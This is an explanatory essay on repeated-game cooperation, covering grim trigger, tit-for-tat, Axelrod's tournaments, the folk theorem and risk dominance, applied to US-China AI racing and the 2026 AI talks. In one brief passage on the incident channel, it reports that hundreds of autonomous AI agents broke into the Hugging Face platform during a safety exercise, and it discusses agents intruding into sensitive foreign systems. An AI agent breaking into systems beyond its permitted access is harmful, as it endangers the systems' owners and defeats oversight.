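# Repeated-game cooperation between rival powers and the winner-take-all problem in AI

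## Unenforced restraint and the claim that AI has a final winner

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. One of its long-standing problems is explaining how rivals keep from hurting each other when nobody can enforce a promise between them. States are the usual example. No world government punishes a country that breaks its word, yet rival countries sometimes go years without taking actions that they could take and would benefit from. The common explanation is that they expect to keep dealing with each other. Each country expects that if it seizes an advantage this year, its rival will retaliate next year, and the harm will outweigh the gain.

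Advanced artificial intelligence does not fit this explanation easily. Some researchers and political leaders think that the first country to build a capable enough system could permanently dominate every other country, which would make the contest strictly winner-take-all. A permanently defeated rival could not retaliate later. If leaders in the United States and China believe the race ends this way, they may have no reason to expect the retaliation that normally restrains them. How far that worry is justified depends on fairly simple mathematics and more complicated facts about AI.

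### One meeting

The standard model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which the police question two suspects separately and each must decide whether to inform on the other. In the game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice, and the two choices together determine what each receives. In the table, the first number in each cell is player A's payoff and the second is player B's.

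| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists label the payoffs T (5) for defecting alone, R (3) for mutual cooperation, P (1) for mutual defection and S (0) for cooperating alone. Any payoffs with T > R > P > S give a prisoner's dilemma. For repeated play, theorists usually also require 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

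If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defecting is better for A in both cases, and B can reason the same way, so both defect and each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would each have got if both had cooperated.

More trust would not fix this in a single round. If A thinks B will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p to A on average, and defecting is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 1 + 4p. Defecting is therefore better by 1 + p, whatever p is. This advantage grows with trust, from 1 when A is sure B will defect to 2 when A is sure B will cooperate. Talking beforehand does not help either, because a promise can change p, but no value of p makes cooperating the better choice.

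Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting alone. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily good for anyone, and here it has the lowest combined payoff of the four outcomes.

### Meeting again

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice round after round and learn something about what happened before. In a single round, a strategy is just "cooperate" or "defect", but in a repeated game it is a complete rule for what to do after every possible history of play. A strategy can therefore include a threat, such as cooperating until the other side defects and then defecting in response.

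A threat matters more when players care more about later rounds. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. The round after that gets δ², then δ³, and so on. A payoff of 3 in every round forever is therefore worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ).

δ is a government's patience multiplied by the chance that there will be another round. A government that values next year at 0.95 of this year, and thinks there is a 95% chance that the game will continue, has a δ of about 0.90. For that government, permanent mutual cooperation is worth about 31 and permanent mutual defection about 10. If the chance of another round falls to 50% while its patience stays the same, its δ drops to about 0.48, and cooperation and defection are worth about 5.7 and 1.9. The benefit of staying on good terms shrinks from roughly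 20 points to less than 4. Political scientists call the effect that expected future rounds have on present behavior the shadow of the future.

A further difficulty is that a player may not want to carry out a threat when the time comes. Theorists therefore use a stricter standard than Nash equilibrium, called subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires that no player gain by changing strategy at any point in the game, including when it is time to punish, so every threat is credible. Repetition allows subgame perfect equilibria in which both sides cooperate, but permanent mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects the other to defect forever can do no better than defect forever itself.

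Between governments, this sort of cooperation takes the form of tacit restraint. Each holds back because it expects its rival to do the same, without a formal agreement or any need for goodwill. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about the bargaining side of this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where adversaries watch each other's behaviour, knowing that the other side is interpreting theirs. A treaty between great powers usually lacks an enforcer too, so it differs less from tacit restraint than it seems to. But a treaty does add a text, which gives the parties some shared idea of what counts as a breach.

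### An advantage that ends the game

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea of a final winner its usual name, "decisive strategic advantage", in *Superintelligence* (2014). The term means a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. He thought that whether any project would get one depends a good deal on how far ahead the leader is and how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. If that takes days and the next project is months behind, the leader gets there before anyone can follow. If it takes decades, several projects probably advance more or less together.

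A decisive lead lets its holder dominate all rivals, but it is final only if those rivals can never recover. A country might in principle dominate everyone for five years and then lose its lead to theft, imitation or its own mistakes. There would then be a later round, and the others would remember what happened in the earlier one.

Repetition can support restraint without an enforcer because each side can punish a defection in later rounds. This works only if the victim is still able to punish. If a defection wins a decisive and permanent advantage, the defector keeps the gain and is never punished. The choice is then the same as in a game played once, except that the payoff for defecting is far larger than 5. A rival who can see this coming has its own reason to move first.

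Nobody has to have built such a system for the problem to arise, since governments act on what they expect. When President Trump told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins", a remark that Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) took from CBS News, he was describing the prize in just these terms. (SI, for "super intelligence", is his name for AI.)

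### What the moves would be

For two AI powers, "cooperate" and "defect" could refer to at least two separate choices. The first is how fast to train frontier models, which are the most capable models and use the most computing power. A power cooperates by delaying or capping its biggest training runs, or by waiting for test results before starting the next one. It defects by training as fast as its chips and electricity allow. The second choice is how much safety work to do: testing models before release, keeping autonomous systems within their permitted limits, and looking for dangerous behaviour. A power defects by cutting this work short to save time.

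How fast a country trains AI systems and how well it does its safety work are separate choices, and the first is easier for rivals to observe. A very large data centre is hard to hide, but a rival government has little hope of detecting from outside that a laboratory skipped three weeks of tests.

AI development has no natural "round" either. A useful measure is probably the time one side takes to notice and respond to what the other has done, which may not match a budget year or a generation of models. Companies train the models, so a government that wants to cooperate has to get its own firms to go along.

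The AI race also may not have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A government that is frightened enough of an accident might prefer joint restraint to racing alone (R > T). One that is sure of winning safely might prefer an open race to joint restraint (P > R), and then no amount of repetition will help, because mutual cooperation would leave it worse off.

Some important moves fit neither label. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese users rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This slows China down, though neither side has agreed to slow itself.

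### The American-Chinese talks of 2026

So far, the two governments have agreed mostly to talk. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) that the first session took place in the United States in September, as part of a round of trade talks.

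Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that their summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments issued closely matching statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The statements announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for AI incidents, but neither commitment limits what either country may train. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026".

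The incident channel is the more concrete of the two, but much of it has yet to be worked out. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. In 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models did break into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, noted that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. In mid-November the channel was not yet operating,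 and senior officials were relying on direct contact with each other, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. The talks had two results, both oral. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human being involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details of what they would be or when the two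 sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

The follow-up session of the official dialogue seems to have been a separate event. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網, reported that the two sides had confirmed the session for 27 November and were preparing for it through their trade-consultation channels. The reports on the Shenzhen summit came out before that date, so it remains unconfirmed whether the delegations met as planned and, if so, what they produced.

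An incident channel does not change the rewards for racing in the payoff table, though it could usefully stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The understanding on military decisions is closer to actual restraint, since each side gives up an option and can rely only on the other's likely response. But it concerns how armies use AI, and Bessent said explicitly that it would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

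Analysts don't expect much more for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future, although he thought Trump found it easier to approve talks because he was confident in the American lead. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, saw that lead as an obstacle. VOA reported that he said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He also said the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows.

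## How expected future rounds sustain cooperation

The harshest simple rule for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, called grim trigger, is to cooperate until the other side defects once and then defect forever. If both sides follow it, they cooperate in every round, and they have reason to keep following it as long as neither can gain by defecting first.

A player who keeps to the rule gets R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). A player who breaks it gets T once. The other side then defects for good, and since the best answer to permanent defection is more defection, the player who broke the rule gets P in every later round. That is worth T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Keeping to the rule is at least as good when

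R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. It does not depend on S, the payoff for being exploited, because the player deciding whether to defect would be exploiting the other.

The two imaginary governments described earlier, with δ at about 0.90 and 0.48, fall on opposite sides of this line. For the first, cooperation is worth about 31 and a breach about 14. For the second, cooperation is worth 5.7 and a breach 5.9, so it defects.

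A threshold of 0.5 is not very demanding. According to the textbook chapter *Repeated Games*, if δ is purely the chance of another round, the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which is two rounds when δ is 0.5. But the threshold rises with the prize, T. If T increases from 5 to 10, the threshold becomes 0.78, and if T is 100, it becomes 0.98.

The threat in grim trigger is credible because, once either side has defected, both expect permanent defection and neither can do better by cooperating alone. The rule is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever δ is high enough. However, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently.

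### A rule that forgives

Tit-for-tat is milder than permanent retaliation. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other side's last move, so a defector can restore mutual cooperation by cooperating once while the other side retaliates. This reduces the penalty for some kinds of cheating.

Tit-for-tat responds only to its opponent's previous move, so the opponent is always in one of two positions, having just cooperated or just defected. The opponent has no reason to change its choice when it returns to the same position. It therefore has only three plans worth comparing: always cooperating, always defecting, or alternating between defecting and cooperating.

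Defecting always brings T once and P afterwards, exactly as against grim trigger, so the threshold is again 0.5. Alternating brings T, S, T, S and so on, which is worth (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation is worth R/(1 − δ), which equals (R + δR)/(1 − δ²). Cooperation is at least as good when R + δR ≥ T + δS, or

δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

In the running example, this threshold is 2/3. A player who alternates gains 2 points in this round and gives up 3 in the next, so the next round has to count for at least two-thirds as much as this one to deter alternation. Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only if δ meets both thresholds, and this is the higher one. At a δ of 0.6, steady cooperation is worth 7.5, permanent defection 6.5 and alternation about 7.8. A player with that δ would therefore cooperate against grim trigger but not against tit-for-tat.

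### Axelrod's tournaments

These thresholds assume that each player knows the other's rule. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod set out to learn which rule does best against opponents who might do anything. He invited scientists who had published on the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs for a tournament. He reported the result in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980).

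Fourteen programs entered, and each played 200 rounds against every other entry, a copy of itself, and a program that chose its moves at random. A program scored 5, 3, 1 or 0 points in each round, and the one with the most points overall won. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points each in a match, and two that always defected would score 200 each.

Anatol Rapoport entered tit-for-tat, the simplest of the fourteen entries, and it came first. Amnon (not Anatol) Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reprint the scores in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* Tit-for-tat averaged 504 points a match, the runner-up 500 and the random program 276. The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a program that never defects first. The eighth entry averaged 472 points, far above the ninth at 401.

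Tit-for-tat won the tournament by doing well with many different partners, though it did not outscore any of them. It can't get ahead because it defects only after the other side has. Against the random program, it got 441 points and its opponent got 442. All eight nice programs got about 600 points from each other, so their order depended largely on two less cooperative entries, which Axelrod called "kingmakers". Against one of these, by Downing, tit-for-tat got 597 points, while the programs that finished third to eighth got between 158 and 309.

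Axelrod then published his analysis and held a second tournament, open to the public, including readers of computer hobby magazines, in which 63 programs competed. He stopped telling entrants how long a match would last, so that nobody could plan a defection for the final round. Under the announced rule, each move had a 0.00346 chance of ending the game, which gives a δ of about 0.997, far above the level required for grim trigger or tit-for-tat to sustain cooperation. Tit-for-tat won again, even though entrants could design programs to beat it.

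Axelrod attributed this success to four properties:

- **Nice.** It never defects first, which keeps it out of needless conflicts.
- **Retaliatory.** It answers a defection at once, so opponents learn that defecting does not pay.
- **Forgiving.** It returns to cooperation as soon as the other side does.
- **Clear.** Its opponents can work out what it is doing and see that cooperating is their best reply.

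### How much depended on the entrants

A program's score in a tournament depends on which other programs enter. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran programs running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times, since some programs make random choices. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns. Nearly all the rest went to a program by Otto Borufsen, which behaves much like tit-for-tat but can escape cycles of retaliation and stops cooperating with opponents that seem random or hostile. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so different random choices could have produced a different winner.

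The field also suited tit-for-tat. Programs cooperated on 75% of moves, and Knight and colleagues point out that many entrants already knew the first tournament's result and had designed their programs to cooperate with strategies like tit-for-tat. When the researchers added up to four outside strategies to the original field, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the tournaments. But when they put all 63 originals into a field of 272, programs trained by machine learning took most of the top places. Borufsen's entry was the best of the originals, in 16th place, and tit-for-tat finished below it. Tit-for-tat also did worse than Borufsen's program when programs occasionally made the wrong move by accident.

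Tit-for-tat's win also depended on the tournament's format. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and imagined a two-stage contest, with three groups of five programs and a final among the group winners. Across all 756,756 ways of dividing up the entries, tit-for-tat won 11% of the contests and the original runner-up won 30%.

Their result weakens the case for tit-for-tat much more than the case for Axelrod's more general advice. Together, the eight nice programs still won 99.7% of the two-stage contests. But all of these results come from contests that included many other programs willing to cooperate, and a government facing one particular rival cannot average its score over many opponents.

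### Threats a victim would rather not carry out

Tit-for-tat has a problem regardless of which strategies enter the tournament. Suppose two players both use it and one defects. The strategy requires the victim to retaliate. If it does, the other player copies that defection a round later, and the two take turns exploiting each other. The victim then gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. If the victim ignores the defection instead, both players return to getting 3 in every round.

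At a δ of 0.9, retaliating is worth about 26 to the victim and not retaliating is worth 30. Retaliating is the better choice only if δ is at most 2/3, but tit-for-tat deters alternation only if δ is at least 2/3. Both conditions can hold only at exactly 2/3. Even there, after a round in which both sides have defected, tit-for-tat has them defect forever, though either would gain by cooperating once. So with these payoffs tit-for-tat is not subgame perfect at any δ. It can be a Nash equilibrium, but only because nobody defects in the first place, so nobody has to carry out the threat.

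The natural solution is a punishment that both sides have reason to carry out. Suppose that after any defection, both players defect for two rounds and then resume cooperating, regardless of who defected first. Neither player can gain by cooperating alone during those two rounds. A player who defects while both are cooperating gains 2 points now and then loses 2 in each of the next two rounds, so the rule deters defection when δ + δ² ≥ 1, which means a δ of at least about 0.62. With three rounds of punishment, about 0.54 is enough. Players need less patience under either rule than under tit-for-tat, and neither rule requires permanent defection.

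### The folk theorem

Repetition can support many outcomes besides the one-shot equilibrium. Game theorists called this result the folk theorem because it circulated before anyone published it. An early version used punishments that the victims of a breach might not want to carry out. In the 1970s, James Friedman showed how to make the threats credible by having everyone revert to a one-shot equilibrium after a breach, as grim trigger does. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) gives the general version for players who discount the future.

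Stating them requires three terms. A player's average payoff is the discounted total multiplied by (1 − δ), so 3 points in every round averages 3. A pair of average payoffs is feasible if some mixture of the cells in the payoff table produces it. A player's reservation value, v*, is the lowest payoff the other side can force on them when they respond as well as possible. In the running example, v* is 1, because the worst B can do to A is defect, and A can always defect in return.

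In the two-player version of the theorem, for any feasible pair of payoffs (v₁, v₂) with v₁ > v₁* and v₂ > v₂*, there is some δ̲ < 1 such that, for every δ between δ̲ and 1, the repeated game has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players' average payoffs are v₁ and v₂. This means that if the players are patient enough, any outcome that gives each of them more than the lowest payoff the other could force on them can be stable.

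Fudenberg and Maskin prove this by constructing strategies in which any breach triggers a punishment. Each side spends a fixed number of rounds limiting the other's payoff as much as it can, and then both return to the original pattern. If either side departs from the punishment, the punishment starts over. The two-round rule above is the simplest case.

Earlier theorists had tried strategies that punish anyone who fails to punish, then anyone who fails to punish that failure, and so on. These strategies work for infinitely patient players but can fail when players discount the future, because each punishment may need to last longer than the one before it, and players give almost no weight to the distant part of a very long punishment. With three or more players, the theorem generally needs an extra condition that lets the group reward those who carried out a punishment.

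### Why the theorem predicts so little

Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes the theorem allows. Suppose A defects in every second round while B cooperates throughout, and both threaten to defect permanently if either departs from this pattern. Over time, A averages about 4 points a round and B about 1.5. B is being exploited, but it still does better than the 1 point a round it would get from permanent conflict. With δ at 0.9, neither side can gain by breaking the arrangement.

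Permanent defection also remains an equilibrium however patient the players are, and more patience only adds other equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example of a prisoner's dilemma in which permanent defection is the only equilibrium when the discount factor δ is below one half. Once δ reaches one half, many other equilibria appear, including full cooperation.

Under the folk theorem, two rivals with a long future might cooperate, fight indefinitely, or settle into a lopsided arrangement in which one side tolerates regular cheating. A government that learns its δ is above the threshold therefore knows that restraint is possible, but not what its rival will do.

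### Invasion by other strategies

Axelrod also imagined a population of competing strategies in which those that score well spread and those that score badly die out. He argued that tit-for-tat could withstand invasion by other strategies there. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, replied that no pure strategy (one that never chooses at random) can withstand every possible mix of invaders.

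The two sides were using different definitions of stability. Axelrod required only that no newcomer score better against the established strategy than that strategy scores against itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* explains. Tit-for-tat meets this requirement if δ is at least 2/3. But a newcomer can score as well against tit-for-tat as tit-for-tat does against itself, and then do better than tit-for-tat against a third strategy.

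Suppose two other strategies enter a population playing tit-for-tat. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move, while tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns exploiting each other, and each averages about 2.5 points a round. Tit-for-two-tats ignores the opening defection and gets 3 points a round after that. It does exactly as well as tit-for-tat against everyone else in this population, so it scores higher overall.

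The takeover can also happen in two steps. García and van Veelen (2018), in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, describe a population of tit-for-tat players into which unconditional cooperators drift. The two behave identically while everyone cooperates, but once there are enough unconditional cooperators, a permanent defector can exploit them. García and van Veelen report that every equilibrium of the repeated game has some path like this out of it, so populations move back and forth between cooperation and defection. The drift is faster if players prefer simple rules, because always cooperating is simpler than tit-for-tat and does just as well in a peaceful population. The economists Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson built this preference for simplicity into their definition of stability.

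In *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (1997), the political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak accept that part of Axelrod's story is false but argue that a weaker form of his main intuition holds. Under a standard model of evolution, retaliatory strategies that cooperate conditionally need a smaller share of the population to become stable than any others, and pure defection needs the largest. Conditional cooperation is therefore the easiest kind of equilibrium to reach and keep, though it can still be overturned.

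The other reply is that real players make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that when errors are always possible, a pure strategy can be stable after all if it is the best response to itself after every possible history. Tit-for-tat fails this condition because, as explained above, a player who suffers a defection from another tit-for-tat player would often do better not to retaliate.

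How much this matters for two governments is debatable, since they are not a population and a government that does badly does not die out. But the drift towards unconditional cooperation has a plausible counterpart. A country that has not needed to retaliate for twenty years may let its means of retaliating decay, and its rival may eventually notice.

### What a threat needs

These results require a next round, though not goodwill or a treaty. If δ is zero, the second term in every calculation disappears, and a breach leads to no future loss. Cooperation can hold even if the players expect the game to end eventually, as long as they cannot identify the final round in advance.

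Each player must also be able to detect the other's defections. Every strategy that supports cooperation here responds to what the other side did, so a player who never finds out about a defection keeps cooperating, and the defector gets 5 in every round instead of only once.

Finally, the victim has to be able to punish a breach. In the grim-trigger calculation, the defector gets P in each round after a breach because the victim stops cooperating. If the breach weakens the victim so that the defector gets some other amount, W, the threshold becomes (T − R)/(T − W). The threshold is 0.5, as before, when W is 1, and 0.67 when W is 2. When W is 3, it reaches 1, which no player who discounts the future at all can meet. If the defector gets more than 3 in every later round, defecting is the better choice however much both sides care about the future.

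## Why a possible equilibrium is not enough: the risk of cooperating alone

The calculation behind the grim-trigger threshold of 0.5 assumes that each side is sure the other will start by cooperating. A real government can't be sure of that, and if it cooperates with a rival determined to defect, it gets S, the worst payoff in the table, before it learns of its mistake.

Suppose each side chooses at the start between grim trigger and permanent defection, which reduces the repeated game to a single choice. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a δ of 0.9, player A's totals are as follows.

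| | B plays grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays grim trigger** | 30 | 9 |
| **A always defects** | 14 | 10 |

The 9 comes from getting 0 in the first round and 1 in every round after that. A now does best by matching B's strategy. Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare.

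Unlike in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, A's best choice now depends on what A believes about B. Let p be the probability A assigns to B playing grim trigger. By cooperating, A gains 16 points if B is playing grim trigger (30 instead of 14) and loses 1 point if B is not (9 instead of 10). A should therefore cooperate when 16p ≥ 1 − p, or when p is at least 1/17 (about 6%).

A less patient player needs much more confidence. At a δ of 0.6, the gain and the loss are both 1 point, so p has to be at least 50%. At 0.55, which is still above the equilibrium threshold, it has to be at least 69%. In general, cooperating is the better choice when

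p ≥ (P − S) / [(P − S) + R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ)].

A player whose belief is below this level does better by defecting. Economists call this range of beliefs the basin of attraction of defection.

### Risk dominance

In 1988 John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a way to choose between two equilibria when theory permits both. A strategy is risk-dominant if it is the better choice for a player who thinks the other equally likely to play either one. For grim trigger, this means that the gain from cooperating with a cooperator must be at least as large as the loss from cooperating with a defector:

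R/(1 − δ) − T − δP/(1 − δ) ≥ P − S.

Multiplying by (1 − δ) and solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S)/(T − S).

In the running example this is 3/5, or 0.6.

Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other dilemma*, applied the idea to repeated games through this two-strategy comparison. Grim trigger can fairly represent cooperation because it passes the test whenever any cooperative strategy does. Tit-for-tat has the same threshold, because it also loses one round to a permanent defector and then defects. Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived the threshold from axioms, which are general principles that a rule for choosing between equilibria should satisfy.

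Unlike the grim-trigger threshold, this one depends on S, the payoff for cooperating alone, because a player deciding whether to start cooperating risks getting it. The next table lowers S while keeping T, R and P at 5, 3 and 1.

| S | Equilibrium threshold for δ | Risk-dominance threshold for δ | Belief needed at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 6% |
| −10 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 41% |
| −100 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 86% |

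A power that expects ruin if it alone holds back is in the bottom row. The figure of −100 isn't extreme, since losing 10 points a round forever adds up to 100 when δ is 0.9. Two such powers might both prefer joint restraint to an open race, and both be patient enough to maintain it once it had begun. They would still race if neither was 86% sure that the other would hold back. More patience would help very little, because δ would have to rise above 0.98 before a 50% chance of the other holding back was enough.

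Even odds are a convention, though. A government with good intelligence might put p at 10% or 90%, and the definition of risk dominance gives no reason for it to act as if p were 50%. Whether the threshold matters in practice depends partly on how people behave.

### What players did in the laboratory

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University undergraduates play the game anonymously through computers. T was 50 points, P was 25 and S was 12, while R was 32, 40 or 48 depending on the session. After every round the computer continued the game with a fixed probability of 0.5 or 0.75, which served as δ. (Dal Bó had earlier found more cooperation with random endings than with a known last round.) Students changed partners at random after each game, and each played between 23 and 77 games under the same conditions.

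The last column of the table gives the share of students who cooperated in the first round, averaged over all games.

| δ | R | Equilibrium threshold | Risk-dominance threshold | Belief needed | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | No belief is enough | 10% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 72% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 38% | 39% |
| 0.75 | 32 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 81% | 26% |
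| 0.75 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 27% | 61% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 16% | 85% |

The groups' cooperation rates diverged as players gained experience. Where defection was the only equilibrium, first-round cooperation fell from 29% early in the session to under 6% after about 110 rounds of play. Where cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, it fell from 31% to 22%. Where it was risk-dominant, first-round cooperation rose from 47% to 71%.

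That is good evidence against assuming that players will cooperate whenever cooperation is a possible equilibrium. It is weaker evidence that risk dominance separates cooperation from defection. With δ at 0.5 and R at 48, cooperation was risk-dominant and most students still defected. Cooperation also declined over time in three of the nine sessions in which it was risk-dominant. How confident a player must be that the other will cooperate is a better guide than either threshold, and with one exception, cooperation rates fall as the required confidence rises.

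Several years later, the same two economists pooled data from 15 papers in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, 2,415 people and 157,170 choices. By the seventh game, 56% of players cooperated in the first round where cooperation was risk-dominant, compared with 16% where it was not. When cooperation was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant, people cooperated about as rarely as they do in games played once. Papers co-written by at least one of the two economists supplied 73% of the subjects, but the main results also held in the data from the other papers.

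One treatment in the pool, run by Blonski and colleagues, closely resembles the case of the power that fears ruin. Its rescaled payoffs were 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and −15 for cooperating alone. Cooperation stayed very low with δ at 0.75, which is well above the equilibrium threshold of 0.5 but below the risk-dominance threshold of 0.9.

The pooled data also show that clearing the risk-dominance threshold does not guarantee cooperation. In two treatments with the same δ of 0.875, cooperation was risk-dominant, yet 86% of players opened cooperatively in one and only about a third in the other. By the formula above, cooperating was worthwhile in the first if a player saw at least a 5% chance of meeting a cooperator, compared with 35% in the second. Cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was worthwhile even for a player who thought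 the other side very unlikely to cooperate.

Fear of cooperating alone may not fully explain how well the threshold predicts cooperation. Breitmoser (2013), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, showed that above the threshold there is an equilibrium that survives small disturbances to payoffs and errors in monitoring. In that equilibrium, players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection and choose at random otherwise. Dal Bó and Fréchette doubt that people play this way. They found that five fixed strategies, including grim trigger, tit-for-tat and permanent defection, accounted for 84% of experienced play in games longer than one round. Their finding also lends some support to the two-strategy simplification, because the cooperative strategies people used most do equally well against a permanent defector.

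### Whether talking first helps

The students in these experiments could not talk to each other. If talking made each player certain that the other would cooperate, p would be 1, S would drop out of the calculation, and the lower equilibrium threshold would apply. *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) tested this with 132 students at the University of Potsdam.

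Andres used payoffs of 100, 90 and 80 points for T, R and P, and either 70 or 0 for S. These are the running example's payoffs on a different scale, with S equivalent to −1 or −15 in that example. Rescaling does not change any threshold. With δ at 0.75, cooperation was an equilibrium in both versions but risk-dominant only when S was 70. Half of the groups had an open chat window for 60 seconds before each game. The percentages are first-round cooperation rates over all five games, with the last game in brackets.

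| | S = −1 | S = −15 |
|---|---|---|
| **No chat** | 51% (53%) | 22% (19%) |
| **Chat** | 97% (100%) | 78% (70%) |

In the harsh version, a minute of chat more than tripled cooperation, even though promises couldn't be enforced. Chat worked at least partly by making students more confident that the other player would cooperate. In the first game of the harsh version, students put the chance of this at 35% on average without chat and 85% with it. Given the payoffs, cooperating was worthwhile only if the chance was at least 80%.

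But the equilibrium threshold was not the better predictor even when students could chat. It is 0.5 in both versions, which implies equal cooperation, yet by the last game every student in the mild version opened by cooperating, against 70% in the harsh one. The average belief in the harsh version had slipped to 69%. Andres proposes an in-between threshold that sets p at 0.9, which gives 0.53 for the mild version and 0.65 for the harsh one.

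The experiment supports the direction of that proposal more than its exact numbers. The δ of 0.75 was above both new thresholds, so the results can't show where the cutoff is. The two versions also began almost level, at 90% and 87%, and each had only 30 students with chat. Andres also cites a 2023 experiment by Boczoń and colleagues, who found that talk lost its benefits once defection was the only equilibrium.

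On this evidence, the American-Chinese dialogue of 2026 could help even though it imposes no limits, because it might raise each government's estimate of p. It would help only if both governments were already above the equilibrium threshold, because below it they would have the same reason to defect after the meeting as before.

### How a small chance of a committed racer spreads

A government's doubts about its rival may concern only the rival's motives, not its strategy. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, modelled two governments that each decide once, at the same time, whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds pays a cost c, and gains a small amount μ if it is the only one to build. A government that holds back while its rival builds loses d. Each government knows its own c but not its rival's.

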